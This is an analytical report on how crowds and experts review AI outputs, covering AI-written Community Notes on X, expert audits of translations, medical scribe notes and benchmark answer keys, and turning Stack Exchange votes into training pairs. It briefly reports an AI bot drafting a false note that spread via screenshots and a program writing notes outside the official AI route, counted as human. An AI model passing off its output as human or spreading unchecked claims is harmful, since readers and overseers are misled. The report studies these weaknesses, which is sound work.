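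A worse case is a division between people who checked and people who did not. Suppose 20 programmers rate pieces of code, and half of them run the code while the other half only read it. They will often disagree in a consistent way, so the formula may treat them as two camps. It would rightly hold back code that looks elegant but crashes, because only the readers would support it. But it would also hold back ugly code that works, because the readers dislike it and the formula treats what the others learned by running the code as just one camp's opinion.

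Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, identify a related weakness in X's model, which gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. They add an estimate of each rater's quality so better raters count for more. Weighting raters by quality would matter even more for AI outputs, where a tax lawyer and someone who is guessing may rate the same answer.

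Someone who can do a calculation should judge whether it is right. Bridging makes more sense for questions on which informed people differ because of their values, such as whether a summary of the abortion debate is fair. For those questions, the developer could also decide in advance which groups have to agree, recruit raters from each, and look at each group's ratings separately. A small group's objection would then be visible even if it barely changed the overall score.

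Bridging also requires many ratings. If the developer kept X's threshold and penalty, a good output with an r̄ of 0.6 would need 18 ratings, or 54 minutes at three minutes each. The raters must also have judged many of the same outputs before, or the formula cannot be used to identify which raters usually disagree with each other.

Before relying on the scores, the developer should read a few dozen outputs from each end of the line. If the long answers are at one end and the short ones at the other, the line measures disagreement about length, and a high score doesn't show whether liberals and conservatives would both find the answer fair.

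## What happened when AI wrote the notes and people judged them?

In September 2025, X began letting AI systems write Community Notes, while human contributors continued to decide which notes to publish. This has become the largest public case of a crowd reviewing model outputs. By June 2026, AI was writing more than half of the notes X published.

### How a bot earns the right to write

Anyone with a verified email address and phone number can set up a bot, an account that a program runs. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at X, describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new bot first submits practice notes that nobody rates, and X's software checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must label at least 98% as free of harassment and abuse. A second model, trained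 on past ratings, must predict that enough of the notes would appeal to raters.

None of these checks tests whether a note is true. A link to a real article passes even if the article doesn't support the claim. Wiki Education found this problem in most of the AI-written Wikipedia articles it examined. Of the 65 accounts that had started the process, 32 submitted notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active in June 2026.

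Each bot then gets a daily quota based on its record. X takes the number of the bot's recent notes that raters found helpful, subtracts the number they found unhelpful, and divides by the total. A bot that scores 10% may write 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may write 500. Among human notes that attract enough attention to judge, raters find 10.4% helpful and 9.0% unhelpful. That is a score of 1.4%, which would allow a bot about five notes a day.

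People can write a note on any post, but bots must choose from lists of posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or, for the longest list, by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether the post is true. The shortest list has about 430 posts a day and the longest about 24,000, and bots need good results to get access to the longer ones. The lists keep bots from flooding volunteers with notes on posts that nobody doubted, but they also delay the bots' notes. The median post is three hours old when it reaches the longest list and ten hours old when it reaches the shortest. Even the longest list misses about a quarter of the posts on which people write successful notes.

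After that, an AI note goes through the same review as any other, except that raters see a label saying that AI wrote it.

### Are the AI notes better?

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built a bot to see how real raters would judge AI-written notes. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. From November 2025 to January 2026, the bot submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and raters gave the two sets 108,169 ratings in total.

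X published 18.0% of the human notes and 13.1% of the AI notes, but this gap may partly reflect timing. Where a post had both kinds, about two-thirds of the human notes came first, and earlier notes collect more ratings. The median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22.

That difference matters because X's scoring formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Under the simplified formula in the previous section, a note with an r̄ of 0.55 would score 0.47 after 51 ratings, above the threshold of 0.40. A note with the same r̄ but only 22 ratings would score 0.39 and stay hidden.

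Li and Bakker also compared individual ratings, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. Raters on the left and in the middle scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, while raters on the right scored them only about 0.01 higher. The advantage that Li and Bakker describe across the political spectrum was therefore close to zero on the right.

Another comparison used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, so that both kinds of note had the same judges. The AI bot's notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score, 0.21 compared with 0.18. When one person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time. They preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2% of the time.

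In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, the R Street Institute, a think tank, analyzed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, of which 24 AI accounts had written 31,464. X published 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones.

| Comparison | AI notes published | Human notes published | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notes (R Street Institute) | 18.0% | 8.9% | People and bots wrote about different posts |
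| Same posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% | AI notes came later and got fewer ratings |
| Same posts and same raters, recalculated (Li and Bakker) | 2.4% | 1.9% | Few ratings remained, and the difference may be due to chance |

The choice of posts could explain most of the gap in the first row. Bots write about posts that users have already questioned, whereas people sometimes write about posts that few raters will see. X published human notes at twice their usual rate on the posts that Li and Bakker's bot chose.

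Some of the "human" notes probably also came from programs. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) mentions a bot that had written more than 50,000 notes in a year, mostly warnings about deceptive websites. The bot didn't use the official route for AI writers, which is how the institute identified AI notes, so the institute would have counted its notes as human.

The R Street Institute also found that, among notes that had received a verdict, raters judged 88.8% of AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of human ones. This comparison excludes more than 70% of the notes of each kind, which were still waiting for a verdict. The institute estimates that X could publish about 6,200 more AI notes if volunteers rated 7,040 neglected ones. The estimate assumes that the neglected notes are as good as the rated ones, but raters may have skipped many of them because they added nothing.

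Beating the average contributor is also a weak test. Miller and colleagues compared X's own bot, the Community Writer, with "top writers", a status that only 3.5% of active human writers have earned. Of the ratings people gave to the bot's notes, 29% went to notes that succeeded, compared with 17% for the top writers' notes. But the bot automatically withdraws notes that start badly, sometimes after only three ratings, so fewer ratings go to its failures. This is a sensible way to save volunteers' time, but it means the higher percentage doesn't show that the bot writes better notes than the best human writers.

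In both independent studies, raters were more likely to call an AI note unnecessary than a human one. They gave this reason in 50.6% of their unhelpful ratings of AI notes in the institute's data, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Among ratings that were less than fully helpful in Li and Bakker's data, the shares were 36.6% and 25.7%. One bot correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. An auditor who checked only for accuracy would approve such a note. Li and Bakker's bot made similar mistakes, although it had skipped 29.0% of the posts it looked at because readers were unlikely to find them misleading.

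### Does "helpful" mean true?

In October 2025 the news channel MSNBC posted a video of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston. A bot with the alias Zesty Walnut Grackle drafted a note that wrongly dated the video to 2017. X never published the note, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz relied on the draft in a post that he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The BBC and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, confirmed that the video was new. The bot later corrected itself, CJR reports.

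The false note reached the public with some of the authority of a fact-check, even though raters had not approved it. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* reports that 930,000 people had written or rated at least one note by December 2024, so X can hardly keep a draft secret. An AI developer who shows unreleased outputs to a crowd runs the same risk. Printing "unreviewed draft" across the text would help, because most screenshots would then include the warning.

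CJR also found false AI notes that raters stopped before they did any harm. According to one, an incident in September 2025 had happened after Donald Trump's presidency ended in January 2021. Anyone who follows the news could catch that mistake, but a wrong figure from an obscure report would be harder to spot. The approval rate alone doesn't show how often raters miss such an error.

Neither the institute nor Li and Bakker had experts check whether the notes were true. The best clue to their accuracy comes from the reasons raters gave when they didn't find Li and Bakker's notes fully helpful. These raters called AI notes incorrect about as often as human notes (24.0% compared with 22.6%). They were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4% compared with 22.3%) or to say that sources were missing or unreliable (21.8% compared with 26.5%). The bot's advantage therefore seems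 to come from its tone and sources, not from making fewer errors that raters noticed.

The bot cited more reputable sources than people did. It linked to Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% of human notes, while people relied more on other posts on X. But a rater may see a Reuters link and approve the note without reading the article.

Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of the notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, but that research dates from 2024, before X admitted AI writers, and covers a subject with plenty of authoritative sources. Professional fact-checkers who took part in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) thought AI could produce notes faster and in greater numbers, but they worried about factual errors. Experts could test whether those worries are justified by checking a random sample of published notes without knowing whether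 a person or an AI wrote each one.

### One company behind half the notes

AI writers' share of public notes grew quickly. In November 2025, CJR reported that eight bots were writing between 5% and 10% of the notes the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes the public saw, according to the news site Indicator, which described power passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

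By June, X held most of that power. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer, which runs several accounts, wrote 52% of the notes X published that month. In October, DiResta wrote in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. The R Street Institute had argued that the most productive bots came from small operators, often individuals, and that new state laws on AI would burden them, but it acknowledged that it did not know who ran the accounts.

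X has a reasonable defense. Its bot uses the same public interface and faces the same quotas as everyone else's, and X has published the bot's code. Most importantly, volunteers still decide which notes appear. X's vice president of product, Keith Coleman, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on the site showed that people valued them.

However, raters can only choose among the notes that someone has written. If the Community Writer tended to overlook misleading posts about one political party, its notes could be slanted as a whole even if each one was fair. Raters would reject a biased note, but people or rival bots would have to notice the missing notes and write them. X's own software now chooses the subjects of about half the notes that readers see, although many users never wanted a technology company to decide what was misleading.

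Relying on one system also means its mistakes may repeat. If Grok gets a new law wrong, the same error could appear in notes on hundreds of posts. Different raters would see each note, but they might all find the explanation plausible.

### Are people leaving?

Indicator describes research that found fewer note requests, contributors, notes and ratings in the three months after Grok's launch. People who can get an instant answer from a chatbot may not bother to request or write a note. Indicator also quotes other researchers who saw a similar drop in notes but warned that they could not prove Grok had caused it.

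Later data from the institute show no clear sign that bots were displacing human contributors, who wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026. But in June 2026, no human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts that had a published one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. It could also mean that fewer people were looking for posts to correct.

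The program would be worse off without its human writers. In the same month, 30% of the posts with a published note had no AI proposal. According to Miller and colleagues, human notes do especially well on fast-moving subjects and those that need nuance.

### The shortage of raters

X published 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than it did a year earlier, just before the first AI writer arrived. Ratings have not kept up with the number of notes. A note needs about 10 ratings to have a realistic chance of publication, and in June 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer.

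AI notes use raters' scarce attention more efficiently. The R Street Institute counted 304 ratings for every AI note that X published and 908 for every human one. This threefold difference arose because X published twice as large a share of the AI notes, and because the average AI note drew about 55 ratings, compared with 81 for the average human note.

Even so, 304 ratings are a lot of work. The institute estimates that a rating takes a minute and a half, so the ratings for each published AI note add up to 7.6 hours, and the 908 for each published human note add up to almost 23. If X paid its raters $15 an hour, each AI note would cost $114 and each human note about $340. Niwa and colleagues paid professionals about $85 to check an entire chatbot answer. The comparison is rough, partly because many ratings arrive after X has published a note and no longer needs them. But crowd review seems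 cheap mainly because X doesn't pay the raters.

The Community Writer is designed to waste less of this work. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a published note. Others reject weak drafts, including one that compares screenshots of the post and the cited source to check whether the images match. As a result, the bot produced 52% of published notes with only 22% of the ratings.

If a filtering model wrongly predicts that people will dislike a draft, no one rates the draft, so the developers never learn that the prediction was wrong. X could measure how often this happens by sending a small random share of the rejected drafts to raters. An AI developer who uses a model to decide which outputs people review should do the same.

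The R Street Institute proposes adding AI raters, whose votes would count for less than people's, and sending human raters first to writers with good records. Prioritizing those writers would get more notes published, but it would also help established bots keep their lead while newcomers waited for ratings. AI raters are riskier because they would learn from the same past ratings that X has used to train its writing model. As a result, they might give high ratings to notes that sound like the ones that model was trained to write.

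### Writing notes together

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes. When an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and the software selects which suggestions to use in the next version.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of the notes that existed by 5 May, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. The software used 37.7% of the suggestions that criticized a source, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgment. About one suggestion in 20 objected to AI being involved at all. The notes generally became more helpful with revision, though a new version was sometimes worse than the one before.

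Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes were published, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. Part of the gap may come from counting every version as a separate note, but posts averaged only 1.8 versions, so counting each post once would raise the rate to at most about 3.3%.

A shortage of raters is a more likely explanation. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for an AI note and 23 for a human one. Each new version also started with no ratings, and only 41% of the people who had rated the first version returned to rate the second. The posts may also have been harder or less visible, since 76.5% had no other notes.

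De and colleagues suggest notifying earlier raters of changes and carrying over some of the information from their ratings. An AI developer would face the same problem if it rewrote an answer after every round of review. Showing the original reviewers only the changes would take much less time than asking new people to review the whole answer.

AI can also combine notes that people have already written. In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had a language model write up to 100 combined versions of several stalled notes on the same post. A second model, trained on past ratings, predicted how a varied group of raters would judge each version, and the researchers kept the one with the best score. The combined note could include only links from the originals, which made it harder for the model to invent a source.

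In a survey covering 100 posts, 42 people preferred the combined note to the best existing one 75.2% of the time. This figure overstates the method's advantage because the researchers included only posts for which their own model predicted that the combined note would win and pass X's threshold, and they left out posts where a human note had already succeeded. They also did not test the notes on X itself. Still, the method uses volunteers' research that would otherwise stay hidden.

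In the opposite arrangement, people write the notes and AI critiques them. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) asked 893 Democrats and Republicans to write notes on political posts. GPT-4 then argued against each note, supported it or restated it, and the participants revised their notes. Another 1,354 people rated the original and revised notes.

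Writers were less willing to use criticism than support, but when they did use criticism, both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to judge that the notes had improved. Whether the researchers told writers that the feedback came from an AI or a human expert made no significant difference.

Mohammadi and Yasseri assigned the type of feedback at random, but the participants decided how much of it to use. Those who took criticism seriously may already have been more careful writers, which would make the criticism look more effective than it was. The study also measured how helpful people found the notes, not whether the notes were accurate. GPT-4 argued against correct notes as well as mistaken ones, so it may have persuaded some writers to weaken a true statement until both sides liked it.

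## Which errors do experts catch, and which do crowds catch?

The ratings on Community Notes reveal little about the errors a crowd misses. To learn about those errors, researchers have to compare the crowd's work or verdicts with those of experts. They have done this for encyclopedias and news since the 2000s, but for model outputs only recently.

### Wikipedia against Britannica

For *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (2005), the journal Nature sent scientists pairs of articles on the same subject, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which. The 42 usable reviews listed 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in the Wikipedia articles and 123 in Britannica's, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per article. The reviewers also found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misunderstandings of an important concept.

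Nature concluded that Wikipedia was close to Britannica in accuracy. Britannica disagreed in *Fatally Flawed* (2006), because Nature's reviewers had found a third more errors in Wikipedia. It also complained that some reviewers had received only extracts, or text from a yearbook or a children's edition, and that Nature had not checked whether the errors they listed were real. Nature refused to retract the article, answering that the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia they were reading, so their mistakes should have affected both equally.

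That answers the complaint about mistaken reviewers well, but the complaint about extracts less well. A reviewer may have recorded an omission where Nature had cut the text, and blind reviewing would not correct for this if most of the cuts were to Britannica's articles. In any case, the test measured only the errors that remained after each encyclopedia's own review. Britannica's experts and editors had approved its articles, and other experts still found about three faults in each.

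Slant is harder to measure than wrong dates. In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018), Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared Wikipedia and Britannica articles on the same subjects in US politics, looking for phrases that Democratic or Republican politicians favor. Wikipedia's articles were more slanted overall and leaned further toward the Democrats. But the gap was smaller for articles with more revisions, and because Wikipedia's articles are longer, it almost disappeared when measured per word. Editors may gradually remove one another's slant on busy pages, but this doesn't help pages with few editors. Counting phrases also misses articles that use neutral words but leave out one side's best argument.

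### Laypeople and fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Jennifer Allen and colleagues, 2021) compared professional fact-checkers with a crowd on 207 news articles that Facebook's software had picked out for fact-checking. Three fact-checkers researched each article, while the crowd, 1,128 Americans recruited online, saw only headlines and opening sentences. The average rating from 12 to 20 people, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers matched one another.

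Matching the fact-checkers was easier than it sounds, because all three gave the same verdict on only about half the articles. Averaging people's judgments cancels only errors in opposite directions, so if a false statement sounds right to most people, a bigger crowd will be more confident in the wrong answer. Some false news is implausible from the headline alone, but a model's wrong answer usually sounds reasonable.

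New stories may be harder for a crowd to judge. William Godel and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, had laypeople and professional fact-checkers judge 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. The crowd did worse than the professionals, even when the researchers used machine learning to combine its ratings. The crowd did best when the researchers counted only people who knew a lot about politics.

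Community Notes contributors can research a post before they write about it. Medical professionals examined a sample of 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines and judged 98% of them to be accurate. But X had already published those notes, so the figure shows only how rarely a false note got through. It doesn't measure how many false posts about vaccines never received a note, so raters could score 100% while approving very few notes.

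### Where note writers get their facts

In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) sorted the links in about 664,000 English-language notes on misleading posts. At least 5% of the notes linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes that raters found helpful and 1% among those they found unhelpful. Earlier researchers had found only 1.2%, possibly because they counted newspapers' fact-checking departments as ordinary news.

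One note in 20 is too few to support Borenstein and colleagues' conclusion that community moderation "heavily relies" on fact-checkers. Their stronger evidence is that notes cited fact-checks more often on health, science and scams, and much more often when a post repeated a conspiracy theory or another widely circulating claim. Few volunteers have time to research such claims from scratch. The count also leaves out people who read a fact-check and then linked to the study it cited. In the earlier research, 55% of links led to news sites and 18% to research, so the crowd depends on reporters and scientists even when it does not use fact-checkers.

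Note writers relied less on fact-checkers when a post used outdated information. One post claimed that California was really a Republican state and that only election fraud hid this. The note explained that the post's map showed Ronald Reagan's re-election in 1984, and linked to Wikipedia. A large crowd is well suited to catching such errors because only one reader needs to recognize the old map.

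An auditor can't always count agreement between a crowd and a fact-checker as two confirmations, because the crowd may have relied on the fact-checker's work. If a note repeats a mistaken fact-check, 50 raters who approve the note based on that fact-check add no evidence. People who review model outputs should record where they found their evidence, so that an auditor can see when several of them relied on one source.

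### Professional translators and fluent speakers

Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, measured how much professional training adds when people check translations. They used 600 translations of short passages from English into Russian, more than 90% of them by machines. The checkers were 35 experts, all professional translators, and 82 assessors, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English and were not required to have translation training.

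Three experts marked the errors in every passage and graded their severity. The researchers used two of these experts as the standard and scored the third against them, just as they scored the assessors. The table shows how many of the severe errors in the standard each reviewer found, and how often the experts agreed when a reviewer called an error severe.

| Reviewer | Severe errors found | "Severe" marks that experts shared | Cost per passage |
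|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 65% | 65% | $4.89 |
| One assessor, comparing two translations | 56% | 63% | $0.65 |
| One assessor, seeing one translation at a time | 50% | 57% | $0.69 |
| Three AI models, combined by one of them | 82% | 71% | $0.17 |

Experts found more of the severe errors than assessors did, but each expert still missed about a third of the ones another expert had marked. The translations were good, averaging 9.3 out of 10, so many of the remaining errors were probably subtle. Assessors did better when they could compare two translations of the same passage, and this cost no more.

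For the price of one expert, a company could hire seven assessors. If two assessors each missed 44% of severe errors, and did so independently, together they would find about 81% of them (1 − 0.44²). The real figure would be lower because some errors are hard for everyone. Each extra assessor would also add false alarms. Popov and colleagues scored assessors one at a time, so their results do not show how well a group would do.

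The scoring also favors the experts. If an assessor noticed a severe error that both experts in the standard had missed, it counted as a false alarm. The results provide little evidence about omissions, since experts marked only about one per 100 passages, compared with more than two mistranslations per passage.

### Judging a kind reply

Showing that a reply lacks empathy is harder than pointing to a mistranslated word. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts judged 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. People wrote all the replies, so the study tests the judges, not AI-written empathy. The experts, who also co-wrote the paper, answered a total of 21 questions across different sets of conversations, including whether a reply validated the person's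 emotions.

On a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, the median agreement between experts across the questions was 0.58, ranging from 0.11 to 0.84. The experts agreed well on things they could point to in the text, such as practical advice (0.77) or an attempt to ask about the person's experience (0.76). They agreed much less on whether a reply showed that its writer understood the person's feelings (0.29). The experts had little training on the questions, so a team that had practiced together might agree more.

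The crowd's median agreement with the experts was 0.33 in the paper's results table but 0.20 in its discussion. Crowd raters gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd rater thought the reply had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. An AI company that trained on crowd ratings might therefore reward replies that a specialist would consider careless.

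But the experts were not clearly better judges of how a reply felt to the person who received it. The people seeking support had rated the replies on six questions, and the crowd's agreement with those ratings was 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd and the support-seekers may both have given generous scores out of politeness. Even so, only the user can say whether a reply helped them feel understood, though experts are the right people to ask whether it follows professional guidelines.

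### Wrong doses and missing diagnoses

AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. In August 2026, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues) examined 565 notes that three commercial scribes had written about 142 consultations. The consultations came from recordings and scripts, so no real patient's care depended on the notes.

AI models did almost all the checking. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes and flagged 5,898 suspected errors that it considered important enough to review. A panel of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then reviewed them, with GPT-5.4 deciding when the two disagreed. The researchers told the panel to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to do so. The panel confirmed 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of them.

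| Suspected error | Reviewed | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 10.7% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

Anyone can confirm a wrong dose by comparing two numbers. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the scribe recorded half that dose. In another, the doctor said the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note gave the advice but left out the diagnosis. To call this an error, a reviewer has to decide that the diagnosis belonged in the note.

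The percentages show how often a very strict panel confirmed suspected errors that another search had already found, not how often doctors or AI models would find each kind of error themselves. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 5 a more lenient instruction for a sample of 1,295 suspected errors, the share it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The kinds of error stayed in much the same order, but the differences between their rates became far smaller.

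Two clinicians checked small samples without knowing the panel's verdicts. One, an author of the study, upheld 20 of the 21 errors the panel had confirmed. The other, who had no part in the study, upheld all 12. But they also judged all 13 of the suspected errors the panel had rejected to be real. Either the panel was too strict, or clinicians tend to accept an error once it has been flagged. An auditor could test which explanation is right by including correct items falsely flagged as errors.

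A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested omissions more directly. The researchers made flawed copies of accurate medical notes by removing a fact or by adding or changing something, then had AI models score both versions. Across eight ways of setting up the task, the models scored the flawed copy lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an addition or change, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it contained an omission. Guessing would give 50%.

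An omission is hard to spot because there is no wrong sentence to check. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, one version of this method flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

Doctors may be better at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite research in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual mistakes. But doctors also leave facts out when they write notes themselves. An audit of 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets found at least one important discrepancy with the conversation in every note. In the larger dataset, more than half of all discrepancies were missing facts, though clinicians may have reasonably left some of them out to keep the note short.

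None of these studies had a crowd look for omissions. Patients might be useful reviewers here, because they know what they told the doctor and have a strong reason to notice a missing allergy.

### Answer keys that experts had approved

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of AI models with 2,500 very difficult questions. According to the research group Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions, competing for a share of $500,000 in prizes. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe two stages of expert review before release, followed by a period in which the public could report errors.

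Many errors got through the review of Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, a non-profit, checked the chemistry and biology questions using AI and human review, and found that about 29% had answers that published research showed to be wrong or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, but scientists have made only a handful of atoms of this artificial element, and it is probably not a gas.

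The exam's organizers did their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated that experts disputed about 18% of them. The two figures are based on slightly different questions and different standards, but even the lower one is high for an answer key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions, most of which needed several steps of reasoning. In 16 of them, the official answer was wrong or made no physical sense.

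The original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. That is enough time to see whether a question is clear and sounds difficult, but finding a mistake partway through a calculation requires doing the calculation. NeurIPS committees had months and still missed incorrect proofs that a parallel committee noticed.

The organizers probably increased the share of questions with wrong official answers by accepting only questions that leading models of the time had failed. A model also appears to fail when its answer is right and the official one is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and models correctly answer 90% of the other 950. The organizers would reject 855 sound questions and keep 95, along with all 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions would rise from 5% to 34%.

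This also means that an auditor looking for mistakes in an answer key should start with the questions strong models get "wrong". In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this clue along with expert review to check the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions corrected only the explanation or the notation, so it does not follow that nearly three-quarters of the answers were wrong. But when the researchers fixed questions with a faulty problem or answer, models' scores on those questions rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. The team works at Alibaba, which develops AI models and so has an interest in how such tests turn out.

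The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. This should have removed many faults, but outside experts would have to work through a random sample of the questions to find out how many remain.

SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, had stricter expert screening. In 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

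About 82 of the 138 problems that OpenAI chose were faulty. It did not choose them at random, so the rate for the whole 500-problem test is probably much lower. But even if the other 362 problems had no faults, the rate would be 16%. The most common fault was a test program that rejected correct solutions because they differed in some detail from the original programmer's. One such program required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description.

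Three experts could easily miss that the test program rejects some correct solutions, because it works perfectly on the solution it came with. The fault shows up only when someone writes a different correct solution. By the time of the audit, models had made a great many attempts, and their repeated failures showed the auditors where to look. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test "Flawed".

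### Who catches what

Catching some errors takes access to evidence more than expertise. Anyone can check whether a source exists by searching for its title. Checking whether a real source supports a claim takes longer, and a specialist may have to interpret the source. Wiki Education's staff and course instructors found many claims in AI-written Wikipedia articles that the cited sources did not support, but only by opening those sources. No study described here gave experts and a crowd the same faulty citations and counted how many each group noticed.

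There is the least evidence about local and cultural mistakes. If a chatbot confuses wedding customs in Lagos with those of another city, someone who lives in Lagos will probably notice, and a professional editor in London may not. But a crowd with only two people from Lagos could still approve the answer. The translation study does not settle this, because both its experts and its assessors were native speakers.

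| Type of error | Who tends to catch it | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures | Anyone who compares them with the original, including an AI model | Fox and colleagues: AI panel confirmed 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and values | A direct comparison of experts and crowds |
| Invented sources | Anyone who looks them up | Wiki Education's staff found them in 7% of flagged articles | How often ordinary readers look |
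| Real sources misread | People who open the source, sometimes only specialists | Wiki Education found them in more than two-thirds of flagged articles | A direct comparison of experts and crowds |
| Omissions | Probably experts; AI models do poorly unless they check a list of facts | Fox and colleagues: AI models were close to guessing | Any test of a crowd, or of patients |
| Faulty specialist reasoning | Experts who work through the problem themselves | Audits of Humanity's Last Exam found errors that quick expert review had missed | Whether a crowd with some training could help |
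| Outdated facts | Probably a large crowd, if someone recognizes the old material | Borenstein and colleagues: such notes cited fact-checkers less often | Tests on model outputs, and a comparison with experts |
| Local or cultural mistakes | Probably people who live there | Almost none | Tests with local and outside reviewers |
| Slanted framing | Probably a crowd with varied views, on a page that many people edit | Greenstein and Zhu: the gap with Britannica was smaller for heavily revised articles | Whether varied raters notice slant in model outputs better than experts |

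## How do verdicts become training data, and what do models learn from them?

Wrong verdicts in training data can change how a model answers everyone, while a wrong answer key only makes its test score misleading. Developers also have to convert most verdicts into a form they can train on. Voters on Stack Exchange, editors on Wikipedia and raters on Community Notes were trying to improve a website, not choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

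### Turning Stack Exchange votes into pairs

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published one way of converting votes. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, scored each Stack Exchange answer as follows:

score = log₂(1 + votes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with a negative vote total got a score of −1. The researchers then paired answers to the same question that had different scores and recorded the higher-scoring one as better, which gave them 5.8 million training pairs.

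| Votes | Score if not accepted | Score if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 to 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 to 21 | 4 | 5 |
| 22 to 44 | 5 | 6 |
| 45 to 89 | 6 | 7 |

Because of the rounding, an answer with 22 votes beats one with 21, but answers with 22 and 44 votes tie, and a tie produces no pair. The rule also ignores age, so an answer from 2010 can beat a better one from 2020 because it has had years longer to collect votes.

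The asker's acceptance adds one point to an answer's score, about as much as doubling its votes. An accepted answer with 14 votes and an unaccepted one with 30 both score 5, so acceptance makes up for a difference of 16 votes. On a busier question, an accepted answer with 150 votes ties with an unaccepted one with 300, so acceptance makes up for a difference of 150.

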